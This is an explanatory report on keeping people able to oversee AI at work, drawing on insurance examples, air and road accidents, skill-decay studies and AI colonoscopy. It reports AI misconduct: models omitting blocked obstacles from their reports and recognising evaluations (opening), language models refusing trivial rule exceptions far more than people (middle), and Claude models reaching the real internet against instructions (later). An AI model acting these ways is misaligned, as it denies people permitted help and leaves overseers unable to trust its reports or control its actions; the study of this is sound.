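Sometimes the AI can't find a file or access a database while it is working, and it finishes the task some other way. Whether a person notices then depends on what the AI reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models it released in November 2026 were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, on two tests, to leave out an obstacle that had blocked their work. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, which substantially reduced these omissions.

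At the insurer, an AI agent might settle a claim from the customer's photographs after failing to open a surveyor's report. If the agent flags the unopened report, a handler can look for the document. Otherwise the claim is grouped with the 955, and even someone who later reads it in the sample may see a tidy file with a reasonable payment.

It is encouraging that instructions helped, because an employer can add them without retraining a model. It is harder to know how much they help in ordinary work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's safety documentation for the two models, which also records that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time. An insurer could check this itself by removing a document from a few test claims and seeing whether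 the agent mentions that it is missing.

### Working out why

Once somebody has noticed an unusual case, they need to find out what makes it unusual. The lodgers' claim could result from a gap in the policy or from a customer's attempt to hide a change of use, and the two call for different responses. A handler needs to know how claims and houses work in general, and what has happened in this claim so far.

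When an AI agent has done the earlier work, the person handling the exception has to reconstruct it from the records. Mitchell and colleagues argue that simple questions about an agent's work, such as why it changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. The records are long and spread across several components, and an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. They describe experienced developers who assumed a coding agent would follow its plan. These developers had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and found even simple problems hard to fix.

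Bainbridge's plant operators had the same trouble taking over a process they had only been watching. Automation researchers now call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Part of the reason is a loss of *situation awareness*, a person's perception and understanding of what is going on.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested how well people make decisions after automation fails. Participants did a car-navigation task with an expert system that took over varying amounts of the decision, then had to continue alone when it failed. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide. They had noticed individual facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. Participants who had kept some part in the decisions lost less awareness of the situation. The experiment was too short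 for anyone to forget how to choose a route, so a loss of skill cannot explain the result. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

### Air France 447

The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how quickly a handover can go wrong. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009. The captain had gone to rest and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected.

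The faulty readings lasted less than a minute, and the aircraft could still fly normally. But the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

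The captain had far more experience than was needed to recognise a stall, and returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured airspeed had dropped so low that the computers rejected the data the warning depended on. When the co-pilot later correctly lowered the nose, valid data returned and the warning came back. Even someone who had watched from the start would have had trouble making sense of this, and the captain had missed the first ninety seconds.

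The co-pilots' case is less clear. They had been in their seats throughout, and the change from a quiet cruise to manual control took them by surprise. But the BEA also found that neither had practised flying the aircraft by hand or dealing with unreliable airspeed at high altitude, so the accident was not purely a failure of awareness. Pilots may also lose thinking skills they once had, which is a separate problem from never having trained for a situation.

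### Telling a lack of awareness from a lack of skill

An organisation can use a fairly simple exercise to tell whether a person lacks awareness of a case or the skill to handle it. It gives the person an unusual case without warning, then a similar one with a full account of what has happened and enough time to read it. If they fail only the first, they lacked awareness, and if they fail both, they probably lack the skill. Without such a test, a manager might send a capable handler on a refresher course when the handler only needed a decent summary of the claim.

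Office workers usually have more time than pilots to understand an unusual case. Most insurance claims can wait an hour while a handler reads the file, whereas the captain of flight 447 had under three minutes. Awareness of the situation is therefore a smaller problem for the insurer on most days, provided that the file is accurate and managers allow the hour. After a major storm, with hundreds of families needing somewhere to sleep that night, handlers would face time pressure closer to the captain's.

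### Choosing a response that the rules do not supply

Even when the handler understands the claim, the policy may not mention lodgers, or it may have a rule that would produce an absurd result. Someone then has to decide what to do, and it helps to know what the rule was for.

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested how AI systems decide such cases. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and a reason to break it, and gave each scenario six levels of severity. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and to pay no more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the severity. Other scenarios involved a late essay, a loan applicant with a low credit score and a pizza delivery outside the permitted area. They gave the scenarios to 303 people recruited online in the United States and to 13 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google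 and Meta. Each person and model had to answer yes or no.

When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people bought it. When a customer had received a shirt that was already torn, 72.7% accepted the return, although the policy required shirts to be in original condition. People also considered how far a request exceeded the limit. Of those asked about a pizza delivery 0.01 miles beyond the limit, 59.6% approved it, while 90.6% of those asked about one 15 miles beyond the limit refused.

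The models mostly refused, however small the departure from the rule. Ten scenarios with six levels each gave 60 comparisons between people and each company's models. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 comparisons, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

Asking the models to reason differently did little. The researchers told some of them to apply a particular ethical theory, and GPT-4o refused to buy the $10.01 flour under each of three theories, giving a new justification each time. Prompting GPT-4o mini to reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's, measured for each scenario and level, only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

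Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, worked better. Some versions learned only from people's yes-or-no answers, while others also saw people's explanations, such as that a company should not hold customers responsible for damage they didn't cause. The table gives the average distance from people's refusal rates, in percentage points.

| Model | No extra training | Yes-or-no answers | Answers with explanations | Explanations, tested on other scenarios |
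|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

The explanations made a large difference for GPT-4o, even though the researchers used only 50 explained answers per scenario against 303 plain ones. Plain answers worked slightly better for Gemini. GPT-4o's results therefore support the researchers' emphasis on teaching a model how people decide, but Gemini's do not. GPT-4o's results cover fewer scenarios because OpenAI's platform rejected several of the training sets.

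The last column may matter most to an employer. Models trained on one scenario came closer to people's decisions on the other nine, so what they had learned applied beyond the training scenario. When the researchers shuffled the severity levels, the models matched people less closely, which suggests that the models had learned to refuse serious departures more often than trivial ones and had not simply become more lenient. Oddly, Gemini did better on unfamiliar scenarios than on those it had trained on, perhaps because the figure for unfamiliar scenarios combines several fine-tuned models, whose individual quirks would partly cancel out.

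The newest models in the experiment date from 2025, so the refusal rates may not describe the systems that companies use now. The fine-tuning results are likely to stay relevant for longer. They show that even these fairly old models could learn to make exceptions to a rule roughly as people do, from a few hundred examples or fewer.

### What the experiment counted as a refusal

In one of its refusals, GPT-4o recommended leaving the flour and telling the friend about the price. A person in the shop could text the friend and have an answer in a minute. The experiment's yes-or-no format recorded this response as a failure to grant an exception, but at work it would often be right, because it passes the decision to someone entitled to make it. Another scenario left no time to ask. A driver waiting at a red light on an empty road sees that someone has fainted on the pavement ahead, and 83.3%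 of people said they would drive through to help.

Strictness can also help the organisation. If the insurer's AI refuses every departure from policy and sends the refusals to staff, staff at least see the cases. An AI that has learned to grant reasonable exceptions will settle many of them itself. Most of its decisions may be good, but the bad ones will be among the cleared claims, where a 2% sample finds few of them.

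Agreeing with the public is also not the same as being right. The participants were not professionals, and the researchers acknowledge that specialists might follow the rules more closely. In the welfare scenario, a family earns one dollar too much to receive food stamps that day, so under the rules it would wait up to 45 days, but 79.1% of the people asked approved the benefits immediately. A real welfare officer might have no legal power to do this, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they thought they had that power.

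### Recording the case

Once the customer has been paid, the handler has little reason to write up the lodgers' claim, because doing so takes time and the benefit goes to whoever receives the next similar claim. If nobody does, the AI will keep misjudging claims of this kind, and staff will have to correct them by hand each time.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, show how some software developers deal with this. They watched 19 experienced developers work with AI coding agents and asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised the agents. The researchers started from an older account of supervision by Sheridan, who studied systems such as autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan's supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from what happened in order to plan better next time.

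Park and colleagues developed a longer set of stages from the developers' diagrams, separating fixing a problem by hand from *updating assets*, which means turning guidance that a developer keeps repeating into something reusable. Updating the assets after fixing an agent's mistake may prevent the next problem. Park and colleagues found the same strategy in public discussions among developers on Reddit.

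The two accounts differ in a way that could matter for skill. In Sheridan's last stage, the supervisor reflects on events, so the lesson stays with a person. An updated instruction file can improve the agent's work even if nobody remembers why the instruction is there. Years later, when the reason no longer applies, staff may not realise that they should remove the instruction. Recording the reason with the instruction would reduce that risk, and the record could also serve as an example for fine-tuning.

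Recording an exception can also do harm when it turns one decision into a general rule. Suppose a handler accepts a late claim because the customer was in hospital. If the insurer adds "accept late claims with a hospital letter" to the AI's instructions, the rule applies to every customer, including those who learn that a letter will get a late claim accepted. Someone has to decide whether the reason for the original exception applies to other claims. The records will also contain only exceptions that somebody noticed, so the rules will improve for cases like the 45 and hardly at all for cases like the five.

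### Which exceptions should stay with people

Some exceptions stay with people because the AI can't yet handle them. The clearest examples are the five claims the AI clears by mistake, since it can't refer a case that shows no sign of a problem. Others depend on facts missing from the file, which a handler might get by visiting the house or phoning a neighbour. The AI's unwillingness to bend a rule looks like a weaker reason to keep people involved, because a little fine-tuning changed it so much. The insurer should test each new model on old exceptions before assuming it still needs staff for them.

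Other exceptions need a person because only someone with authority can depart from the rule. The friend can allow an extra cent for flour, but a shopper who spends it without asking is guessing that the friend would agree. An insurer can give permission in advance, for example by letting the AI pay up to $200 beyond a limit when the customer was not at fault. The rules then cover any claim within that allowance, so it is no longer an exception. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that following the rule strictly may be better where an exception could have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. In those cases the organisation has good reason to leave the decision to someone who can answer for it, even if the AI can predict that decision well.

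Better models will reduce the number of exceptions that people handle because the AI cannot, so the insurer may need fewer people who can do that work. But people will still need skill to make decisions that require their authority. A manager who must approve a departure from the rules has to understand the claim well enough to refuse approval, and may not have been involved in the case before the AI made its recommendation.

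## Judging when work is safe to continue

The software engineer deciding whether to freeze releases during the checker's outage has to act without the kind of facts an insurance handler can usually gather before deciding an unusual claim. Error detection has a right answer, because a change either contains a fault or doesn't. The engineer may have to decide when there is no fault, and the decision depends on how likely harm is and how much would be lost by stopping.

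A sound decision can therefore look like a mistake afterwards. If the engineer freezes releases for a day and every change turns out to be fine, the freeze may still have been right.

### The stopping threshold

Suppose that a day's freeze costs the company $20,000, and that a release that corrupts customer records would cost it $2,000,000. If the probability of that harm is p, carrying on has an expected cost of p × $2,000,000, while stopping costs $20,000 whatever happens. Stopping is the better choice when p exceeds the cost of stopping divided by the harm avoided:

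p > 20,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.01, or 1%

The table shows what happens when the engineer follows this rule but misjudges the probability.

| True probability | Engineer's estimate | Decision | Expected cost of decision | Expected cost of better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | Continue | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.2% | 2% | Stop | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 20% | 5% | Stop | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The engineer's estimate only needs to be on the right side of the threshold. In the first two rows, the wrong estimate reverses the decision. In the third, the estimate is four times too low, but the decision stays the same because the estimate and the true figure are both above 1%.

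A freeze may prevent only half the harm, perhaps because some bad changes have already gone out. The harm avoided then falls to $1,000,000 and the threshold rises to 2%. The engineer may also be able to pause briefly and find out more. Under the rule, an engineer facing a 0.8% probability of harm would carry on, at an expected cost of $16,000. But if a $1,000 check would settle whether the danger is real, the engineer could run it and freeze releases only if necessary, at an expected cost of $1,160. Escalating to someone who knows more works in much the same way, as long as they answer before the harm occurs.

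### What practice adds

Practice can give people a *calibrated* sense of probability, meaning that the things they consider 1% likely happen about one time in 100. This is difficult to learn from one's own accidents. Someone who carries on 50 times, at a true risk of 3% each time, has more than one chance in five of never seeing any harm, even though all 50 decisions were wrong by the rule above. Those who stop also get little feedback, because they may never find out what would have happened. Many of the missing cases have to come from near misses, simulations and other people's accidents.

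Practice also teaches people which signs matter. An engineer who has handled many releases by hand knows that one odd change to the payment code deserves more worry than 50 changes to the colours of buttons.

Experienced people may be more willing to accept the cost of false alarms. If the true probability of harm is 3%, an average of 97 in every 100 stops will be unnecessary. Those 100 stops cost $2,000,000 in total and prevent, on average, three harms worth $6,000,000. An engineer who has seen a bad release understands why the 97 unnecessary stops were justified, while a newcomer who has seen only unnecessary stops may conclude that the person calling them is too nervous.

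### Authority, time and blame

An employer's incentives can lead someone to the wrong decision even when they judge the risk well. Imagine that a needless freeze would cost the engineer $2,000 in lost bonus, while a disaster when they were in charge would cost them $18,000. The engineer would then gain from stopping only when the probability of harm was above 10%, ten times the company's threshold. The company could change this by protecting the bonus, but not by giving the engineer more experience.

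Practice also cannot give people the power to halt a release or enough time to decide whether they should. Gaube and colleagues list available time, resources and clear responsibilities among the organisational conditions for effective oversight.

The rules of some dangerous industries include a right to stop. In the United States, federal aviation rules give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft's operation and allow the pilot to break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires. A nuclear plant may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if this is immediately needed to protect the public, but a licensed senior operator must approve it.

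American offshore oil rules give more people the right to stop work. Any worker may stop a job that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, and the employer's procedures must grant workers this authority and let them use it without fear of reprisal. Whoever receives the order must comply immediately. Work resumes only when the named person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed.

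### US Airways flight 1549

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so a captain in trouble has to choose how to come down. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 carrying 155 people took off from New York's LaGuardia Airport, struck a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the captain announced a return to LaGuardia about 22 seconds after the strike. When the controller offered a runway there half a minute later, the captain answered, "we're unable. we may end up in the Hudson".

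The captain turned down a second LaGuardia runway, asked about Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, and ruled that out too. The aircraft came down on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after hitting the birds. Everyone survived, though five people were seriously injured.

The captain later called a return to LaGuardia an "irrevocable choice". Once the aircraft had turned back, it could not have reached any other landing place, and the direct route crossed Manhattan. Landing on the river would almost certainly wreck the aircraft, but the river was long and smooth, and landing there put fewer people on the ground at risk.

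The NTSB used a simulator to test the alternative of landing at an airport. In 15 usable runs, pilots who knew what was coming turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed, and eight landed successfully. Investigators also tried one run with a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand the situation and decide, and that landing failed. A single run proves little, but even an immediate turn worked only about half the time. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the best chance of survival.

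The captain had 19,663 hours of flying experience but had not trained for this situation. The airline's simulator exercise for a double engine failure began at 25,000 feet and ended when one engine restarted. Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, and the crew had time for only about a third of it. Without waiting for the checklist, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, which kept the aircraft's automatic stall protection working. Broad experience seems to have carried over to an emergency that nobody had rehearsed.

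Better instruments would also have helped. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were beyond recovery, because nothing in the cockpit showed how badly they were damaged. The NTSB asked for engine systems that show pilots whether an engine can still produce thrust. Under heavy workload and stress, the captain also flew the final approach more slowly than intended. The decision to land on the river was good human judgement, but machines could better supply some of the information it needed.

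### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her movements. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

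Uber's engineers had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second at that point, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because they worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator when that second began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would not brake hard to soften it. The engineers had in effect set a stopping threshold in advance, and they relied on the operator in cases where it was too high.

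The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It ruled out her driving experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. She knew how to take control and had the authority to do so at any moment, so a lack of skill or permission doesn't explain why she didn't.

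Uber had made inattention more likely and harder to notice. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second operator from its test cars. Cameras faced the remaining operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. The company had no safety division or corporate safety plan. The test fleet had covered this route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB noted that people become worse at detecting failures in automation as those failures become rarer. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency among the contributing factors.

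Uber later expanded operator training, but it also changed the conditions of the job. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also stopped suppressing automatic braking. The operator in Tempe had been alone and had to stay ready for an emergency that almost never happened, whereas on flight 1549 two pilots shared the work and the captain's full attention was on the emergency.

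### When an AI system judges the danger

AI systems can misjudge danger in ways that resemble human error. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, examined tests in which its Claude models reached the real internet although their instructions described a simulation. It found that models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Researchers showed the results that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had received during its incident to separate copies of the model, one result at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions during the incident.

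The model's low initial estimate was reasonable because the instructions had ruled out internet access, but it failed to revise that estimate. Anthropic concluded that the context of the task had biased the model's reading of evidence it could otherwise interpret. By contrast, within about half a minute the captain of flight 1549 had abandoned his announced plan to return to LaGuardia. People do not always manage this, and accident investigators call pilots' tendency to continue with a plan after conditions have changed *plan continuation bias*. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally decreased across its released models, so the 1% figure should not be applied to newer ones.

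Machines already make other safety decisions better than people do. Uber had switched off the Tempe car's built-in Volvo emergency braking system to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations, cited by the NTSB, suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or reduced its force.

Driverless taxis provide much larger and more recent evidence. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, reports that over about 271 million miles up to June 2026 its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or roughly three instead of 58. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for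 human drivers. The gap varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

These figures cover driving as a whole, including many small decisions about when to slow down or stop. Such decisions come up constantly, so engineers can learn from the results. The decision whether to keep a fleet on the road during a flood arises much less often, and a low crash rate on ordinary days is weak evidence of who would make it better.

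### Better judgement, or someone to answer for it

Each result like Waymo's weakens the argument that people should keep safety decisions because they make better ones. But Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people have a lasting advantage, because good practical judgement means seeing what matters in a particular situation in a way that no set of rules can capture. A military system, for example, might correctly identify enemy soldiers as legitimate targets but miss the moral reasons for not attacking them.

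Wood and Rebera add that if anyone could codify this ability, somebody would probably have built it into the machines. This is less convincing, because AI systems can learn from examples things that nobody has written down. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues fine-tuned learned to bend rules in a more humanlike way, though nobody gave them a rule for when to do so. But there are far fewer examples of grave and unusual decisions, so the human advantage may last longer there.

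Wood and Rebera also point out that people can bear moral responsibility and machines cannot, which would be a reason to involve humans even if the machine judged better. But the Tempe crash shows that responsibility can fall on someone with little power over the conditions that led to the harm. Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reported that an Arizona prosecutor had found the company not criminally liable. Billeaud and Snow's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported that the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and accepted three years of supervised probation. She had neglected her task, but she had not chosen to limit the car's automatic braking or to remove the second operator.

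Accountability is therefore a better reason to have people with real power set the threshold than to make a person watch every decision. An AI system may estimate the probability of harm better than anyone on the staff. But the other two numbers in the rule, the cost of stopping and the harm avoided, depend partly on how much weight the organisation gives to its own money and to other people's safety. Someone should answer for that choice and, as with exceptions to a rule, have enough skill to recognise when the AI's estimate is implausible and refuse approval.

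Under an arrangement based on the offshore rules, either a person or an AI system could stop work, but only a named person could restart it. With a threshold of 1%, it is worth letting the AI stop work too if at least one in 100 of its additional stops prevents the harm. The arrangement would not suit a flight or a surgical operation, where stopping halfway can be more dangerous than continuing.

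## How experienced staff lose skills they stop using

The captain of flight 1549 had a long career and was still flying. An engineer who handed detailed code checking to an AI service three years ago may have had as long a career but has little recent practice at checking code. Psychologists call the loss of unused skills *skill decay* and have studied it since the early twentieth century.

### How fast unused skills fade

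Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles in their meta-analysis, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*. In a typical experiment, people learned a task to a set standard, stopped doing it, and took another test after a gap. The researchers measured the loss in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores spread around the average. The average loss after more than a year was 1.4 standard deviations in the paper's summary and about 1.3 in its detailed results. With either figure, someone who began in the middle of the group would fall to about the level of its weakest tenth.

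That figure comes from only three results, while half the results come from gaps of one to seven days. Losses also don't rise steadily with longer gaps. They average 1.0 standard deviations for gaps of up to a week but 0.65 for gaps of one to three months, probably because different studies used different tasks. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence that skills fade than of how quickly they fade.

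It also shows that performance fell more on mainly mental tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than on physical ones, by an average of 1.15 standard deviations compared with 0.75. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32. Someone who returns to a task after a long gap may therefore work at close to their old pace but make many more mistakes, and a manager who counts finished reviews would notice little change.

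*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a larger meta-analysis with 1,344 results from 457 reports, covers skills that involve movement, such as medical procedures. It estimates that people who don't use such a skill lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. These figures don't apply directly to reading code or a contract, which involves almost no movement.

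These studies may also overstate how much skill experienced staff lose, because many participants had only just learned the task. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (Vlasblom et al., 2020), a review of 40 studies, all but one of them medical, found that novices who did not practise after training lost skill faster than those who did. Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations in studies relevant to workplaces. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) found that people retain complex, real-world tasks better than simple laboratory ones. An engineer with 20 years of practice will probably forget how to trace a fault more slowly than a student who learned last month.

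### Pilots who leave much of the flying to automation

A pilot can fly every week and still hardly practise some parts of flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examines how this affects experienced crews. It builds on a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

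Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (breaking off a landing and climbing away) with different amounts of automation. Only two said they ever turned off both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) to practise. Even so, their control of the aircraft was mostly sound. On the arrival, they missed 15% of assigned speeds and 10% of assigned altitudes without these aids, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot, but with so few pilots these differences were not statistically significant.

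The pilots had much more trouble when they navigated without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and sets up each leg of the route. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the approach. Only one of the 16 finished without a navigation error. Nearly all of them could still operate the older radio equipment, but they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

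The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns pilots of such failures. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, as happened on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half set it off four times or more. Pilots who said they practised puzzling failures in training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones.

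Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so some may always have been poor navigators. But every pilot reported considerable training in the older method and none had kept practising it, which makes a loss of skill quite likely. Inattention may also have contributed, since pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. The researchers suggest that these pilots habitually stop following the flight when the computer is navigating, and so lose the skill, though distraction on the day could also explain the errors.

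Recent practice seems to count for more than a long career. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 pilots whom a European airline had chosen at random. Each flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in a simulator, in gusty wind and low cloud, without autopilot or flight director. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the four groups:

| Group | Average flying hours | Average landings in the past 30 days |
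|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Short-haul pilots stayed closer to the ideal flight path than long-haul pilots. Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul predicted performance better than rank did, and recent practice mattered more than total hours or years since flight school. Part of the gap could come from the aircraft, because the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the larger A340, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike.

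Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, avoided that difficulty by testing 66 pilots who all flew the same family of Boeing 737s. Each flew an approach by hand with one engine shut down. Here too, pilots who had done more hand-flying recently performed better, especially in controlling airspeed, but longer-term hand-flying experience was not associated with better performance. An examiner judged 22% of the pilots noticeably weaker than the rest, although none had failed the licence check they took just before. Neither study proves that practice caused the difference, because pilots who enjoy flying by hand may be better at it and also do it more often.

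These results differ from those of Casner and colleagues, who found manual control largely intact, mainly because the studies measured errors of different sizes. Casner and colleagues counted large departures, such as 300 feet from an assigned altitude, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations from the ideal path. A pilot can be rusty by the finer measure and still land safely. The navigation errors in Casner's simulator were more serious, which fits the earlier finding that mental skills fade faster than physical ones.

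### Doctors who use AI in colonoscopy

Aircraft automation is decades old and mostly follows fixed rules. The most direct evidence on modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Hospitals track each doctor's *adenoma detection rate*, the share of their examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works.

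Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had the AI, the doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Zhou (2025) reviews these results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

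Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline between 2021 and 2023 at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked how detection changed over time. In examinations without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the system arrived got better, and weaker ones showed no significant change.

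A much larger American study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the health service for military veterans. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received AI devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 without them (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*).

| Country | Comparison | Result | What it says about unaided skill |
|---|---|---|---|
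| Poland | Examinations without AI, three months before and after its introduction | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Suggests a loss, but no centres without AI for comparison |
| Japan | Examinations with and without AI over three years | No decline without AI | Suggests no loss, at a single centre |
| United States | Facilities with and without AI devices, before and after | Rose by 4.2 points with devices, fell by 0.7 without | Very little, because the doctors had the AI available |

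The American result is good news for patients, but it reflects the combined work of the doctors and the AI, so it could hide a fall in the doctors' unaided skill.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the study's researchers answer that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the doctors were unlikely to need AI to see them. They think the two groups of patients more likely differed in some way that the matching did not account for. If so, comparisons between the groups need care, but the steady detection rate without AI is still evidence against a large loss of skill.

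### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The Polish study compares the same centres before and after a change, so it can show that detection fell. Other things may have changed at the same time, so it can't easily show why.

One possible explanation is that the mix of patients changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors find adenomas in 35% of patients over 60 and 15% of younger ones, and that the doctors' skill stays the same. If the share of patients over 60 drops from 67% to 37%, the overall detection rate drops from 28.4% to 22.4%, the same fall as in Poland.

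Such a large change in age would have been obvious, and detection still fell after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Men made up about 45% of the later group and 38% of the earlier one, and doctors found adenomas more often in men, so this change should have raised detection. The mix of patients could explain the fall only if the two groups differed in something the researchers didn't record or couldn't fully adjust for. The time of year or a general trend at the centres could also have had an effect. The American study can partly rule out such causes because it followed facilities without the devices over the same period, but the Polish study had no such comparison.

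Lower effort could produce the same figures without any loss of skill. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. A doctor used to the AI might hurry a little on days without it. The researchers suggested that doctors could become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the AI, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. Zhou also cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths. If that habit carried over to examinations without AI, doctors would miss growths they could still recognise.

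Effort and habit seem more likely explanations than forgetting. These doctors never stopped doing colonoscopies without AI, and three months is a short time to forget something practised for 28 years. If forgetting were the cause, we would also expect a larger loss over three years in Japan, where doctors also alternated between examinations with and without AI.

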